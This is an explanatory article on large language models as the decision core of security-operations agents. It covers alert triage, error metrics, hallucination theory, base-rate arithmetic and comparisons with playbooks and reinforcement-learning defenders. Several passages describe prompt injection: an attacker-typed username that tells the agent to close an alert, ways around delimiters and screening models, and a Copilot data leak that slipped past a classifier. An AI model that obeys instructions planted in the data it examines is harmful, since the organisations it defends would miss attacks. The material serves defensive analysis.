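# Language Models as the Decision Core of Security Agents: Reliability in Rare Cases

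## What a language model does when it runs a security agent

A security agent is software that carries out a security task over several steps, choosing its queries and actions as it goes. Its decision core is the component that chooses each step and gives the final verdict. For most of the history of security automation, that component was a set of rules people wrote in advance. In many newer agents it is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to read and produce prose, code and log entries. These agents work mostly in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams and systems that monitor organisations for attacks and respond to them.

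### One alert, from detection rule to closed ticket

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested an agent on recorded logs from a web server under attack. The logs included a burst of 286 failed attempts to log in as one user, daryl.

The server writes a line to its log for every failed login. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers such lines from machines across the network into one searchable store. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) says that a well-configured SIEM then checks the data against rules and a baseline of normal activity. For example, a rule might fire when an account has more than fifty failed logins in ten minutes. The SIEM then raises an alert, and the SOC's software may automatically open a ticket for it. *Incident Response Recommendations and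 Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, suggests opening tickets automatically for certain types of alert.

In alert triage, an analyst decides whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it for deeper investigation. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents an agent that copies the human routine, describes the analyst writing a query, filtering the logs it returns, and loosening the query or trying another lead when the search stops turning up evidence.

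In daryl's case all 286 failures came from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. An attacker working through a login page on the server could produce that pattern, as could a forgotten backup job that still uses an old password. The analyst therefore checks whether daryl's password changed recently, whether any attempt succeeded after the failures, and whether the server received odd web requests at the time. If the backup job is the cause, the analyst notes the reason and closes the ticket. If the evidence points to an attack, the analyst passes the case to more senior staff, who first contain the attack, for example by resetting daryl's account or isolating the server from the network. The ticket closes when the clean-up is done.

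In triage, an escalated alert gets a second look, but a closed one may never get one, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. A real attack behind a closed alert can then proceed undetected.

### The agent loop

An LLM agent takes over the analyst's role. The agent that Eilertsen and colleagues built is a useful example because it separates what the model decides from what ordinary code does. The alert in their test contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour", so the conclusion depended almost entirely on the investigation.

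1. Fixed code runs an overview query, which counts events and lists the most frequent alerts and addresses. It sends the result to the model together with the alert.
2. The model picks up to four queries from a ready-made list, may write one more of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. *Here the model decides where to look.*
3. Fixed code checks the plan and runs it. The code allows only searches that change nothing, confines the database queries to a set time window and returns at most five rows for each.
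4. The model condenses the results into a summary with a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Here the model decides what counts as evidence*, because the next step works from the summary alone.
5. The model reads the summary and answers "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or "requires further investigation". *Here the model decides whether to stop, and on what verdict.*
6. If the model wants more evidence, the loop goes back to the choice of queries. The code permits two passes in all.

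In one example run, the model returned "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9 and recommended an immediate reset of daryl's password. This agent only makes recommendations, but an agent with permission to act must also decide how to respond to the attack. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) give the example of a model deciding whether to isolate a compromised machine at once or let the attacker continue in a controlled environment to learn what they are after. Immediate isolation reduces the risk but may alert the attacker that the defenders have noticed. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying isolation can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access in the meantime.

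Eilertsen and colleagues ran four small models 100 times each on the attack logs. When a model saw only the alert and the overview, it never gave the verdict "malicious". With the full loop, each model gave that verdict in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs. On logs from a quiet period, the models behaved very differently in the same loop. Claude 3 Haiku correctly answered "benign" in 89 runs, while GPT-5-mini asked for a second pass in 98 runs and ended on "uncertain" in all 100. The test used one attack scenario with an invented alert, so it is weak evidence about other attacks, but it does show that models given identical instructions can differ widely in when they choose to stop.

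Other agents leave more decisions to the model. In the common reason-and-act pattern, the model issues one query, reads the result, and then chooses the next. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents that start from a single alert and can call four kinds of search on a SIEM, plus a lookup that identifies machines. The model chooses what to retrieve and when to stop, up to a cap on the number of calls. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so errors can compound. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, describes how a wrong early hypothesis leads to a poor query, which returns data that entrenches the hypothesis.

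### Other possible decision cores

The oldest alternative is the playbook, a response procedure that people write in advance and software executes as fixed steps. The software is usually a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. A playbook for daryl's alert might lock the account for an hour after fifty failures and notify the analyst on duty. People made the decision when they wrote the procedure, and the software only matches the case to it. However, the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt services.

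Reinforcement learning produces a different kind of core, a policy that maps the defender's observations to its next action. The policy learns by playing a simulated attack many times and receiving a reward or penalty for each move. A popular simulator, CAGE 2, has 13 machines, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the defender's entire view of them as 52 bits, four for each machine. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), the defenders trained for 500,000 steps, in 200-step games, against an attacker program with hand-written tactics. The policy can choose only from a predefined list of actions, and *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that the simulator's list falls short of what human defenders can do. Such a policy could not read daryl's log lines. Its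 input would show that something was wrong with a machine, and it would pick the response that had earned rewards in training.

A symbolic planner works from an explicit description of the network and of each available action, including what must be true before the action can run and what it changes. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, such as "no attacker session on any server, and the payment system still running". *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes planning agents, which build their sequence as they go using a maintained model of the network, from scripted agents, which run the same steps every time. The quality of the plan depends on the accuracy of that model. If it lists a compromised server as clean, the planner will not include steps to remove the attacker from that server.

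In most hybrids, the LLM proposes actions and fixed code checks or executes them. In Eilertsen and colleagues' agent, for example, code vets each query. *Ask the Expert* (2026) gives the LLM a less direct role, as adviser to a reinforcement-learning policy. Software validates the advice, which in one of the two simulated networks can contain only three kinds of action (analyse, remove, restore). Such checks catch malformed or forbidden requests but not well-formed mistakes. Vinay observes that a model that misreads the evidence can still produce a syntactically perfect query that searches the wrong place.

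### What it means to make the model the default

An LLM is an organisation's default decision core when it decides each case unless an exception sends the case elsewhere, such as to a person or a playbook. In the usual form, which Li and Zhu describe, the agent handles routine detection and response independently and escalates to human operators when a situation is ambiguous or high-impact, such as a suspected compromise of a mission-critical system. Rules or people can instead decide by default, with the model giving advice on request.

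It matters whether fixed code or the model triggers the exception. Fixed code can check whether a machine is on a list of critical systems. If the exception depends on the model reporting that it is unsure, the model is still deciding, and it will never hand over a case when it is wrong and confident. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the consultancy Dariel, argues in IT-Online that the limits that matter most belong in the agent's permissions. An instruction in the prompt not to disable privileged accounts will probably work, but an agent that lacks the permission can't disable one whatever it concludes.

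Practitioners and researchers disagree over whether the LLM should be the default, and the disagreement turns largely on rare cases.

### Three kinds of rare case

A rare case is a situation that is uncommon in ordinary operation. The agent may read unusual input, an attacker may have arranged the situation, or part of the system may have stopped working.

Unusual inputs come from legitimate activity that doesn't resemble the cases the agent's designers tested or the model's training data. The backup job with the old password is a mild example. A stronger one is a company merger that moves thousands of accounts to new addresses over one weekend.

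Attackers choose some of the agent's inputs to get a particular verdict. Many login services record the attempted username exactly as the visitor typed it, so an attacker can enter a username that reads like a note from the IT department saying that the alert is a test and can be closed. This is prompt injection, in which the model takes text in the data as an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a failure to keep instructions separate from the content the agent is supposed to examine. Attackers may do just as well without writing instructions, by spacing the login attempts to look like a backup job.

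Degraded conditions are failures of the tools, the data or the model itself. A SIEM query may time out. The model's provider may have an outage, or the model may refuse the task because the logs contain what looks like a request for help with hacking. Missing data is harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers. A SIEM search for events on the other two comes back empty, and an agent can easily read that as a sign that nothing happened. Tsegai and colleagues built their test software to record a rejected query and an empty result as different outcomes, and a deployed agent needs to make the same distinction.

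The categories can overlap. For example, an attacker who deletes logs deliberately creates a degraded condition. The division is still useful because each category needs a different test, using unfamiliar but harmless data, deliberate deception, or tools that a tester has broken.

### Counting the errors

In triage, an alert is either malicious or benign, and the model either escalates or dismisses it, which gives four outcomes. An "uncertain" verdict counts as an escalation if the alert then goes to a person.

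| | Agent escalates | Agent closes |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Harmless activity | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent catches, TP / (TP + FN). The false-negative rate is the share it closes as harmless, FN / (TP + FN), so the two add up to one. When an agent can act, a containment action against a harmless target also counts as a false positive. Slankamenac suggests that a business might tolerate mistakes in one or two percent of immediate actions, provided someone can reverse them.

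Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even if an agent misses every attack, which is the most serious error here. The test set of Tsegai and colleagues has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 relate to an attack and 1,022 do not. An agent that closed every alert unread would be right 82% of the time but have a recall of zero. An agent that escalated every alert would have perfect recall but would not reduce the analysts' workload.

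Recall in triage also covers only activity that set off a detection rule, since an attack that raises no alert never reaches the agent. It is usually calculated over alerts rather than intrusions, and one intrusion may set off dozens of alerts. An agent that closes half of them may still expose the intrusion through the other half, but if an intrusion raises only one alert, an agent that closes it misses the intrusion.

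### Capability and dependability in late 2026

Commercial agents can already carry an investigation from alert to verdict, and some go on to act. Google's triage agent collects evidence and produces a verdict with an explanation. SC Media's *The agentic SOC* reports that such agents can cut a half-hour investigation to a minute, and that supervised containment is the next step. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) covers the July release of an agent that the company designed to contain high-confidence identity threats on its own. Neither report gives an error rate. Tsegai and colleagues measured errors in research agents and found that five common ways of organising an agent around GPT-4.1 each wrongly closed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts, while their own design, with the same model, closed 3.1%. GPT-4.1 dates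 from April 2025, so these figures don't describe the best models now available, but they do show that a model's dependability at a task can vary with how engineers build the agent around it.

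## Arguments and theory: why rare cases decide the question

Both sides of the dispute over LLM decision cores appeal to rare cases. Supporters argue that playbooks fail first in situations nobody foresaw, and that a model can at least reason about them. Opponents reply that the model also fails in such situations, that its failures are harder to spot, and that an attacker can create these situations on purpose.

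### The case for the model as default

A playbook contains steps only for conditions its author thought of. If it locks accounts after fifty failed logins, it locks daryl's account whether the cause is an attacker or a forgotten backup job. An LLM can read a log line in an unfamiliar format, guess the cause and write a query to test that guess. This ability matters more as attackers rely less on malicious programs, which software can recognise by known features. e2e-assure, which runs detection and response for customers, cites a figure from the security firm CrowdStrike that 82% of detections involved no malware. Attackers who avoid malware log in with valid credentials and use tools already on the machines, so a defender has to reason about the sequence of events.

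Supporters also compare the model with what happens to alerts today, when many organisations don't have enough analysts to read them all. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security column from the security vendor Exaforce, describes organisations concluding that if they wait, alerts will go uninvestigated and backlogs will grow. The column doesn't give the share of alerts that goes unread, but a made-up example shows why it matters. If analysts spot 99% of the attacks in the alerts they open but have time to open only 30% of alerts, chosen at random, they catch about 30% of attacks. A model that reads every alert and spots 80% of attacks catches far more. Real teams open the most suspicious alerts first and would do better than 30%, but an attack that looks minor stays at the bottom of the queue.

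Attackers also move quickly. According to CrowdStrike's 2026 report, as cited by e2e-assure, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first compromised machine to others (the "breakout time"), down from 48 a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker was copying data out four minutes after getting in. An analyst who needs half an hour to investigate will, on average, finish after the attacker has reached other machines, even if the analyst opens the alert at once.

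In *The Defender's Window*, a post from August 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman draws the practical conclusion: "Give your security team an agent." He wrote it after a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At OpenAI, he writes, models triage almost all initial alerts before people see them, and the company increasingly connects detections to limited automatic responses. People still make the decisions with the highest impact.

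His advice to other organisations is more cautious than this account of OpenAI. He tells them to start by having an agent review old, resolved alerts with read-only access while a person makes every decision, rather than by building an autonomous SOC. Later, the agent can triage live alerts, and after that it can automatically close narrowly defined false positives. Most of his other steps concern finding and fixing vulnerabilities. An engineer can test a patch before releasing it, but a wrongly closed alert gets no such test.

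### The case against

SC Media's *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats*, a commentary from SimSpace, responds directly to Brockman, arguing that putting untested agents into production invites disaster. Almost 80% of the security leaders SimSpace polled were highly confident in their agentic capabilities, but teams of similar maturity scored 30% for readiness in its simulations. SimSpace has an interest in selling simulations, and the commentary doesn't explain how it calculates the score. Better testing could meet this objection to haste, but other objections concern how LLMs work.

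Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, start from US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of fighter pilots. A pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, trying to do so faster than the opponent. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their instruments, because faking a radar return takes physical means. A security agent observes text, some of it written by the attacker, and acting faster helps little if the attacker controls what the agent sees.

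An LLM receives its instructions and the material it examines as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Nothing in the sequence marks which tokens have authority. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which visitors typed database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. According to e2e-assure, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

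Schneier and Raghavan consider several repairs and find a way around each. If designers put delimiters around untrusted text, attackers can type the delimiters too. If some instructions outrank others, attackers can claim the higher rank. If a second model screens the text, attackers can target that model as well. e2e-assure describes how researchers at Aim Labs made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data with a single email that nobody had to click on. The attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier. Microsoft patched the flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

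Part of this argument applies to every decision core, since an attacker who deletes log entries also misleads playbooks, planners and human analysts. But an LLM can also follow instructions written in a username, which a playbook that only compares the username with a list can't do. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can have only two of three properties: fast, smart and secure. Checking every input takes time, and limiting the model's abilities removes the flexibility that made it attractive. Their argument is based on design rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a particular agent.

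An LLM's decisions can also vary for reasons unrelated to the case. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models answered logically equivalent questions differently depending on the wording, gave too much weight to whatever came first, or favoured evidence that fitted an earlier assumption. In triage, the order in which a SIEM returns its rows could therefore affect the verdict. The studies are good evidence that such weaknesses occur, but many tested models that are now several generations old, so the size of the weaknesses may have changed.

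Anyone can check a playbook's decision by reading the rule and running it again. An LLM can explain its decision, but the explanation may be fluent even when the verdict is wrong. e2e-assure considers this the hardest failure to control. When the model meets a new kind of attack, it may get each fact right and still give a wrong account of what happened, with as much confidence as in a routine case.

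Accountability is the least developed of the objections. If a playbook isolates the wrong server, responsibility can be traced to the person who wrote the rule and usually to another who approved it. With an LLM, it might lie with the model's developer, the vendor that built the agent, the team that gave it permission or the analyst who clicked "approve". In the SC Media commentary, Flavio Villanustre, chief information security officer at LexisNexis Risk Solutions Group, complains that OpenAI helped create the threat and now recommends that users pay it for the defence. He wants the company to adopt higher safety standards, but his complaint doesn't settle who is responsible for a wrong containment. e2e-assure adds that approval by a junior analyst who lacks the experience to question the model is not a real control. Such an analyst would be formally responsible for a decision they weren't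 equipped to judge.

### Reasoning only over established facts

In a design between the two camps, fixed code finds the facts and the model only interprets them. e2e-assure calls this "judgement, never discovery". Its platform works out from the logs which machines and accounts were involved and in what order. The model then reasons over that record and must cite the identifier of every event behind its conclusion. Before any action follows, fixed code fetches those events from the SIEM and applies rules to confirm that they match the model's claims. If the check fails, the platform withholds the conclusion. The platform uses fixed code for this check instead of a second model because two models of the same kind tend to fail in the same way.

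In daryl's case, the code might establish that 286 logins failed, all from the server itself, that no login succeeded afterwards, and that daryl had changed his password the evening before. The model could propose the backup job as the cause, citing the password change. The code would then confirm that the change happened and that it came before the first failure. If the model had invented the password change, its explanation would fail this check.

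Exaforce makes a similar argument in its Help Net Security column. It says that a model makes errors when it has to work out how accounts, machines and settings relate from scratch in each investigation, so the software should maintain a map of those relationships and give it to the model. Exaforce also suggests that buyers ask whether the system pauses an action or proceeds when data is missing.

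The design deals well with invented evidence, but it may miss the traces of an unforeseen attack because someone has to decide in advance which facts the code will extract. It therefore shares part of the playbook's weakness. Checking citations also does not guarantee that the conclusion is correct. An attacker can make real events resemble a backup job or type an instruction as a username, and the code will find nothing false because the records are accurate.

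e2e-assure acknowledges part of this problem and adds what it calls a council. Several different models examine the same evidence, one arguing that the activity is harmless, one that it is malicious, and one checking only whether the chain of evidence holds. If they disagree, a person decides. The company accepts that this sends more work to people just when something unusual is happening. It also requires human approval before an agent isolates a domain controller, a server that manages logins for a whole network, and it admits that this costs speed. The agent prepares the case in advance so that the person can decide quickly. The company has an obvious interest in recommending its own product, but its reasoning is specific enough to test.

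### Why models guess about rare facts

All three positions depend partly on what a model does when it doesn't know something. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. The theory covers pretraining, in which a base model learns to imitate the text in a large corpus, and post-training, in which developers adjust that model to follow instructions and, among other things, avoid falsehoods.

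For pretraining, their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person's name with a date of birth, so a model can only learn the date by reading it. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the corpus, while someone else's may appear once, in an obituary. The singleton rate measures how common such one-off facts are:

singleton rate = (questions answered exactly once in the training data) / N

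Here N is the number of training examples, and "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many facts don't appear at all. Alan Turing devised the estimator behind this reasoning, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. Turing's estimator gives the next sighting about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never read. A model that imitates text full of dates will answer with a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Base models should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

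The exact result is a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The number m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third term, which allows for chance, subtracts nearly 12 points for a million training examples but only half a point for a billion.

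The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model is calibrated to the training text. For all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/m each, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because scaling those probabilities up or down to close a gap would improve the model's predictions. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the error rate is at least about 19%. Kalai and colleagues describe a method whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound under the same assumptions.

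An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". The newer theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, the training data contain no errors, each fact has only one wording, and later questions come from the same source as the training data. Errors in the data or several wordings for each fact would probably make hallucination more frequent.

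The most important assumption is calibration, which here means that the model imitates its training text well. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in this sense. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for well-calibrated base models, and post-training could in principle remove it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep hallucinating because of how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose among models by such scores, so they tend to select models that guess.

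"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

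*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, tests how abstaining affects a model's score under ordinary grading. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers conflicted. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way but also fewer right ones, so a ranking by accuracy would penalise the safer method.

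Abstaining can reduce hallucinations, but it also leaves more work for people. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. GPT-5-Mini declined about half of all the questions. In a SOC, a person must handle every alert on which the agent abstains, so an agent that abstained at that rate would only halve the queue.

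Two papers from 2026 suggest that better grading may not be enough to eliminate hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) proves that a model which generates statements beyond its training data must hallucinate at a comparable rate. It also observes that the 2023 bound, under some of its assumptions, becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough, so that bound doesn't rule out eliminating hallucination with more data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) traces the problem to limited memory. In the paper's idealised setting, even a model with perfect data and optimal training can't store every patternless fact, and the most efficient use of its memory is to give some falsehoods high confidence rather than abstain. If deployed models behave this way, their confidence is a poor signal for when to hand a case to a person.

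### When the agent can look things up

These results concern facts that a model learned in training. An agent investigating daryl's alert can query the SIEM to find out when he changed his password. The singleton rate therefore can't be used to predict how many attacks an agent will miss.

Memory still matters when the agent interprets what it finds. It may have to know what an unusual error code means, whether a program belongs to a legitimate backup product, or what traces a rarely used attack technique leaves. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave confident, wrong answers. Security logs contain many such abbreviations, some of them specific to one company. An agent can also look these up, if it recognises that it needs to and the company has written down what they mean.

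Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a search doesn't produce a confident answer. A security agent faces this situation when a query times out or the relevant server sends no logs. Developers who score the agent only on correct verdicts would then encourage it to guess when escalating is safer.

The 2025 paper also mentions distribution shift as a source of error, in which a question differs substantially from the training data. This is closer to most rare security cases. After a company merger, for instance, the agent may have every relevant log entry and still mistake the sudden move of accounts for a mass theft. The paper gives no error rate for such cases. The theory makes it reasonable to expect confident mistakes on unfamiliar material, but only experiments on security tasks can show how often they occur.

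### Ten attacks in ten thousand alerts

Even a low error rate has large consequences when attacks are rare. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its agent has a recall of 97%, about what Tsegai and colleagues measured for their own design, and correctly dismisses 73% of harmless alerts. On an average day the results are:

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes | Total |
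|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 2,697 | 7,293 | 9,990 |

The agent sends analysts about 2,700 false escalations a day. Its precision, the share of escalated alerts that are attacks, is 9.7 / 2,707, or about 0.4%. Analysts must review roughly 280 escalations to find one attack, and the agent still misses about two attacks a week.

The agent saves work. At five minutes per alert, reading all 10,000 would take 104 eight-hour shifts a day, while reading only the escalations takes 28. Better recall would barely change that workload, so analysts would notice it much less than a higher dismissal rate. If the agent dismissed 99% of harmless alerts, false escalations would fall to about 100 a day and precision would rise to about 9%. This pressures a team to tune its agent to close more alerts, even though the worst errors are among the closed ones.

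Those errors are hard to find afterwards because only about one in 24,000 closed alerts is an attack. A team that rechecked 100 randomly chosen closed alerts a day would find a missed attack about once every eight months.

The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues applies here if closing an alert counts as answering and escalating it counts as abstaining. Suppose a correctly closed alert earns one point, for the analyst's time saved, and a wrongly closed attack loses L points. Closing is then better than escalating only if the probability that the alert is harmless exceeds L/(1 + L). Before anyone reads it, an alert in this SOC has a 99.9% probability of being harmless, which is enough if L is below 999. For an alert the agent closes after triage, that limit rises to about 24,000. If reading an alert costs five dollars, closing is better as long as a missed attack costs less than about 120,000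 dollars on average. Many intrusions would cost less than that, but one that shuts down a hospital or a factory could cost far more, so a single threshold for every system makes little sense.

### How an average hides a weak group

The calculation so far treats all attacks as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that an agent catches 99% of common attacks but only 40% of the rarest 1% of attacks. Its overall recall is still high:

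0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.984, or 98.4%

A buyer who sees only the 98.4% would not know about the weak group. A test with 225 attack alerts, the number in Tsegai and colleagues' set, would contain about two of the rare kind, too few to reveal the problem.

Average recall is a fair summary as long as attackers keep using the same mix of methods, but they can change it. If the rare type grew to a tenth of all attacks, overall recall would fall to 93.1%, and at half of all attacks it would be 69.5%. An attacker who knows the weakness and can exploit it faces 40% recall from the first attempt, whatever the average.

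This changes which improvements are worth making. Raising recall on common attacks from 99% to 99.5% lifts the average to 98.9%, while raising recall on the rare type from 40% to 80% lifts it to only 98.8%. A team that optimises the average would therefore choose the first improvement, which is the wrong choice because the second cuts the determined attacker's chance of getting past the agent from 60% to 20%.

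An attacker can find a weak group without inside knowledge by buying the product, or using the model it runs on, and testing attacks in private until one gets through. If many organisations rely on the same model, an attack that works against one may work against the others. Persistence can be effective against prompt injection defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences and, by e2e-assure's account, bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time.

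This freedom is limited, because the rare method may be expensive or unsuited to the attacker's goal, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. An intrusion also often raises several alerts. If an agent had an independent 40% chance of catching each of three alerts, it would catch the intrusion 78% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a technique once is likely to misunderstand it again. A separate detection method, such as a rule that works without the model, offers better protection than a second look by the same model.

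Playbooks and human teams also have weak groups. A playbook misses every attack that its steps don't cover, and a human team misses every attack whose alert nobody opens. An attacker can target those gaps too. A model's 40% recall on a weak group therefore doesn't show that an organisation should prefer rules or people. To choose, it needs to know how each option performs on the attacks it handles worst, and whether the options share blind spots.

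## Controlled comparisons with rules, planners and trained policies

A language model's weaknesses count against it only if another decision core would do better on the same task. Few studies have tested this directly, and their results conflict. Most used simulated networks, where researchers can run the same attack against several defenders.

### Rules against a model on six alerts

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues ran a small triage experiment in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). They invented six alerts, including a known malicious file, a burst of login attempts and a port scan, and added details such as each machine's importance. They then used fixed rules, and separately an agent built on Mistral, a lightweight model running locally, to escalate or close each alert. Neither escalated a harmless alert. Recall was 0.75 for the rules and 1.00 for the agent.

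With six alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean that the rules caught three of four attacks, so the whole difference between the rules and the LLM is one alert. Lazer and colleagues conclude that LLM triage can reduce missed detections without losing precision, but four attacks are far too few to show this. A model that catches 75% of attacks in the long run, the same rate as the rules here, would still catch all four in about 32% of such tests, and a model that catches 50% would do so in about 6%. The result also depends on who wrote the rules, since one more rule might have caught the missed attack.

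Two-thirds of the test alerts were attacks, whereas a SOC might see ten attacks in 10,000 alerts. Two harmless alerts are too few to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The prototype does show that a small model can return verdicts in the required format while the surrounding software logs them and blocks any action that would change something.

### Two roles, three networks

Simulators let researchers test thousands of decisions instead of six. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) used one to test whether an LLM could replace a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL). An RL policy is usually tied to the network it trained on, so changing the network can require substantial retraining. An LLM already has general knowledge and might defend any network without further training.

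The experiments used Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines divided into subnets. A planner and an executor share the defence. The planner picks a subnet to defend and keeps to it for five steps. At every step, the executor either places a decoy in that subnet to divert the attacker, isolates a machine there, or does nothing.

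The attacker is a script that enters at a random machine and follows a fixed sequence. It looks for other machines, scans them, gathers information, moves to another machine (lateral movement), gains higher privileges and disrupts a server. The defender sees only what the detectors report. For each machine, this includes the current alert, a fading record of earlier alerts, and an estimate of how far the attack has got. Fixed code turns this into text for the LLM.

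Doppalapudi and colleagues compared three configurations. In RL+RL, trained policies serve as both planner and executor. In LLM+RL, a language model replaces the trained planner, and in LLM+LLM it replaces the executor as well. They tested six language models with 3 billion (3B) to 70 billion (70B) parameters, two of them specialised in cybersecurity. Each configuration ran for 20 episodes of 100 steps.

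In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of steps in which the attacker moved to another machine. The second is the percentage in which it disrupted its target. Lower is better for both.

| Planner + executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL + RL | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B + RL | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
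| Llama-3.3-70B in both roles | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B in both roles | 2.10 / 0.60 | 2.25 / 0.25 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B in both roles | 7.10 / 3.80 | 6.95 / 3.90 | 4.60 / 2.95 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B in both roles | 6.35 / 0.15 | 10.20 / 3.20 | 1.85 / 0.85 |
| Trendyol-70B in both roles | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in both roles | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

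With Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, lateral movement stayed at about 1% of steps on every network, and the attacker almost never reached its target. The 32B model did nearly as well. The RL policies were much less effective on larger networks, even though each network had its own.

Replacing only the planner helped little. On the largest network, all six LLM planners left lateral movement between 10.75% and 13.05%. Three of them, with 8B, 32B and 70B parameters, produced identical scores, so a more capable planner made no difference with that executor. On the smallest network, the 70B planner made things worse, raising successful disruption from 1.22% to 16.45% of steps.

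Size and specialisation didn't guarantee a good result either. Trendyol-70B, one of the cybersecurity models, was almost as good as the best model on the 15-machine network but nearly as bad as the RL baseline on the 1,010-machine network. Testing it only on the small network would have missed this weakness. Foundation-Sec-8B, the other cybersecurity model, did poorly on the middle network and well on the largest. All the runs share one random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is luck.

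### How far the Cyberwheel result reaches

The experiment lacks a fourth configuration, an RL planner with an LLM executor, so the gain could come from the executor alone or from having the same model in both roles. Doppalapudi and colleagues name that configuration as the next thing to test.

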